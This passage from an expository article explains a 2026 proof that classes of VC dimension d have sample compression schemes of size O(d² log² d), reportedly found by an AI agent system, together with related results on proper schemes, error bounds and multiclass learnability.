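Moran and Yehudayoff remove the dependence on n by exchanging the roles of rules and patients. Each patient acts as a yes/no rule about rules, dividing them by the answer they give for that patient. Patrick Assouad proved that the VC dimension of this *dual* class is less than 2ᵈ⁺¹. A random list of rules whose length is proportional to the dual dimension comes within 1/8 of the strategy's success rate on all elements at once, however many there are. Since 2/3 − 1/8 is about 0.54, the majority vote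 of the list is right on every element. Keeping about d elements for each rule on the list, with side information recording which elements belong to which rule, gives a scheme of size 2^O(d).

The dual dimension can be much larger than d. For example, a class can have 1,024 rules and one point for each way of dividing them into yes and no. Its dual dimension is 1,024, because the points divide the rules in every possible way. But 1,024 rules can label at most ten points in all possible ways, so d is only 10.

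The same difficulty blocks another route to the conjecture. Floyd and Warmuth suggested adding rules to a class until it became a "maximum" class, then using their scheme for maximum classes. Cai and colleagues recount a 2024 proof that this can raise the VC dimension exponentially, because adding rules never lowers the dual dimension, which in a maximum class is at most about twice the VC dimension.

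### Points that stand for rules

In November 2026 Cai and colleagues proved the weaker conjecture. Their scheme keeps O(d² log² d) elements and O(d log² d) bits of side information. It also ends in a vote, but the vote is weighted. It avoids the dual dimension because it doesn't need a short list of rules.

Before any data arrive, the compression and reconstruction functions are given the same arbitrary order on the rules in the class. The proof treats the class as finite, and an earlier theorem extends the result to infinite classes. The compression function then keeps a set W of sample points, whose labels don't matter. Two rules are in the same *cell* if they label every point of W identically, and the first rule of each cell in the order is its *representative*. W and the order determine all the representatives, and by the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma there are at most (|W| + 1)ᵈ of them.

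For example, let the class be the clinic's 1,024 evenly spaced cut-offs, ordered from lowest to highest. Suppose one of them fits every record and the largest measurement with a no label is 0.29. If W contains only this measurement, without its label, there are two cells, the cut-offs up to 0.29 and those above it. The representative of the second cell is the lowest cut-off above 0.29, and it labels every record correctly.

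Rules in a cell need only agree on W, so with an unhelpful order the first rule in a cell can be a bad one. The proof must therefore find a set W whose representatives can be weighted so that, at every sample element, at most a quarter of the weight is on rules that are wrong there.

### Limiting the number of rounds

The proof builds W in rounds and tracks a weighting of the whole class, with total weight 1. At the start, W is empty, there is one cell, and all the weight is on a rule that fits the sample. Each round moves weight within cells towards earlier rules, then adds points to W, which split the cells so that later rules can become representatives.

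Moving weight to earlier rules may introduce mistakes. The error at a sample element is the weight on rules that mislabel it. Each round may raise this error by a small amount δ, chosen so that the error never exceeds 1/16. The process stops when the representatives hold at least a quarter of the weight. Discarding all other rules then multiplies the error by at most four, so it is at most 1/4, as required.

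To decide how to move the weight, Cai and colleagues set up a second game. Two players each choose a weighting that keeps each cell's total weight the same and respects the error limit. A cell comes up with probability equal to its weight, each player draws a rule from it, and the earlier rule wins. The game is symmetric, so it has an equilibrium weighting that no permitted weighting beats more than half the time. The proof uses this equilibrium as the next weighting.

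Error limits at certain sample elements keep the equilibrium from putting more weight on earlier rules. Linear programming duality turns those limits into a probability distribution over the sample elements. If a fraction g of a cell's weight lies between an earlier rule in the cell and a later one with positive weight, an element drawn from this distribution separates the two rules with probability at least 2δg.

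In the smallest example, a cell contains a rule b that errs at one sample element x₀ and a later rule c that fits the whole sample. The equilibrium puts as much weight on b as the error limit at x₀ allows and the rest on c. Only the limit at x₀ binds, so the distribution always selects x₀. Adding x₀ to W separates b from c, and c becomes the representative of its own cell.

In larger classes, what happens next depends on how the weight is spread:

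- If at least half the weight lies in cells where a single rule holds more than half of the cell's weight, one batch of points separates each of these heavy rules from all earlier rules in its cell. The heavy rules become representatives, and together they hold more than a quarter of the weight, so the process stops.
- Otherwise, more than half the weight lies in cells without such a rule. About 2/δ elements drawn from the distribution then split these cells substantially, and the process continues.

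The process cannot continue for long because each such split adds information. The *entropy* of the cells is the average number of bits needed to say which cell a randomly drawn rule belongs to, under the current weighting. It starts at zero, and each round that continues raises it by more than 1/128 of a bit. Moving weight within cells does not change it. But entropy is never more than the logarithm of the number of cells, so after r rounds

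$$\frac{r}{128}\;<\;\text{entropy}\;\le\;d\log_2(|W|+1).$$

W grows by the same number of points in every round, so the left side grows linearly in r and the right side only logarithmically. The process must therefore stop within R = O(d log d) rounds. Each round adds 32R points, so W ends up with O(d² log² d) points.

### Rebuilding the vote

The representatives now include enough good rules, and the kept labels let the reconstruction function identify them. The compression function chooses which labels to keep by the *multiplicative weights* method. It begins with equal weights on all representatives and finds the sample element where the weighted vote has the largest error. It keeps that element with its label, lowers the weight of every rule that mislabels it, and repeats. After O(d log d) steps, the average of all the weightings has an error below one half at every sample element, so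 the majority vote under that average labels the whole sample correctly.

The reconstruction function uses the kept elements to repeat the steps and arrives at the same weights. The side information gives the order of the steps and marks which elements also belong to W. The number of steps depends on the logarithm of the number of representatives, so even a pool of (|W| + 1)ᵈ rules adds little. In the 2015 scheme, each rule on the list had its own kept elements.

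Cogentic, a Google system that coordinates many AI agents, found the proof using the Gemini 4 Carbon model. The researchers asked it to resolve the conjecture and gave it no hints about the approach. Its first scheme had size of order d¹⁶ up to logarithms, which it reduced to d⁶, d³, d² log³ d and finally d² log² d. The computation cost about $344. The human co-authors, who include Warmuth and Moran, then simplified the proof and wrote the exposition.

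### What remains open

The O(d) conjecture is still open. The scheme uses only O(d log d) labelled elements, so almost all of the excess over O(d) comes from the unlabelled points in W. Cai and colleagues hope to settle the conjecture by finding a way to choose fewer of these points.

A weighted vote of rules need not belong to the class. For example, a majority vote of three rectangles can mark out a region that is not a rectangle, which a clinic that has to publish a rectangle could not use. A scheme is *proper* if its reconstruction function always returns a rule from the class. Also in November 2026, Chernikov proved in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that every class of VC dimension d has a proper scheme of total size 2^O(d).

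Chernikov's proof uses a majority vote as an intermediate step. Either a short list of candidates contains a rule from the class that agrees with the sample, or a few points narrow the class to one with a smaller VC dimension on that sample. The dimension can fall at most d times, so the search ends. The bound is exponential, like the one from 2015, so these two results do not give a proper scheme of near-quadratic size.

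### Consequences for error bounds

By the 1986 argument, a scheme with k elements and b bits reaches an error of at most t with about (k + b)/t records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The new scheme therefore needs about d²/t records, while the best learning algorithms need about d/t. For d = 20 and t = 0.01, this is 40,000 records compared with 2,000. The exponential scheme would need about 100 million.

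The constants are too large for practical use. For rectangles, the proof allows up to 49,152 rounds and more than 77 billion kept elements, although keeping four is enough. With constants this large, the realisable bound would be vacuous for fewer than 200 billion records.

Even ignoring constants, a scheme that grows with the sample can be smaller in practice than the new one. Boosting keeps on the order of d log n elements, which for d = 10 exceeds d² log² d only when n is above about 10³³. The new scheme matters as a proof that a polynomial size is always possible, rather than as a method for analysts to use. Cai and colleagues bound its size but not the time needed to find the kept elements.

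Proving the full conjecture would not necessarily close the gap, because the generalisation bound for a scheme of size d includes a logarithmic factor unless the scheme is stable or has some other special property.

### Learnable classes without bounded schemes

The equivalence between learning and bounded compression fails for some natural extensions of yes/no rules. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, studied rules that may be undefined at some points. For example, a rule might label only patients at least a certain distance from a dividing line, to express the assumption that no patient falls close to it. A sample fits such a rule only if the rule is defined at every point in the sample.

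Partial classes of finite VC dimension are still learnable, but some of VC dimension 1 have no compression scheme of bounded size. One place where the 2026 proof breaks down for partial classes is its counting step. Suppose a class contains every rule whose value at each point is either "no" or undefined. Its VC dimension is zero because no rule ever takes the value "yes", yet the rules divide N points in 2ᴺ ways. The number of cells is then no longer polynomial in N, so the limit on the entropy no longer holds.

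Every learnable class of rules with more than two labels still has a bounded scheme if the number of labels is fixed. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024) shows how to convert yes/no schemes that end in a majority vote into schemes for several labels and for numerical predictions. Cai and colleagues combine this conversion with their result and, for several labels, get a size of the same form as before, with d replaced by the *graph dimension*. Comparing every rule with one fixed labelling, and recording only where they agree, gives a set of yes/no patterns. The graph dimension is the largest VC dimension these patterns can have over all choices of the fixed labelling.

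When the number of labels is unlimited, a class can be learnable even though its graph dimension is infinite. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, mention recommender systems, where new products keep appearing, as a reason to study this case. In an extreme example, every set of patients has its own code, and the rule for a set gives that code to patients in the set and "none" to everyone else. The class of these rules has infinite graph dimension, but a single patient labelled with a code identifies the rule, so the class is easy to learn and has a compression scheme with k = 1.

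The *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension* determines learnability here. It is the largest d for which there are d points and a finite, non-empty set of labellings such that, for every labelling in the set and each of the d points, the set contains another labelling that differs only at that point. With two labels, only the set of all 2ᵈ labellings has this property, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension. In the example with codes it is 1. Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. Their proof uses compression schemes whose size grows as a power of log n.

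*Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression* (Pabbaraju, 2024) constructs a class of DS dimension 1 for which any scheme must keep a number of elements that grows almost as fast as log n, where n is the sample size. The first version of *Proper PAC learning is compressing* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) extended its result to several labels, but that part relied on a false theorem.

Learnability and bounded compression are still not equivalent when a rule may return a short list of possible labels. *List Sample Compression and Uniform Convergence* (2024) shows this by adapting the construction for partial classes. Even with only three labels, some class is learnable by rules that list two labels but has no bounded scheme whose rebuilt rule lists two. For any fixed list length, there is also a class that is learnable with single predictions but has no bounded scheme that returns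 lists of that length.

A compression scheme whose size grows slowly with the sample can still give a useful error bound. For example, a scheme that kept (log₂ n)² of n records would keep 177 of 10,000 and 397 of a million. At δ = 0.01, the realisable bound would fall from about 0.09 to 0.0035.
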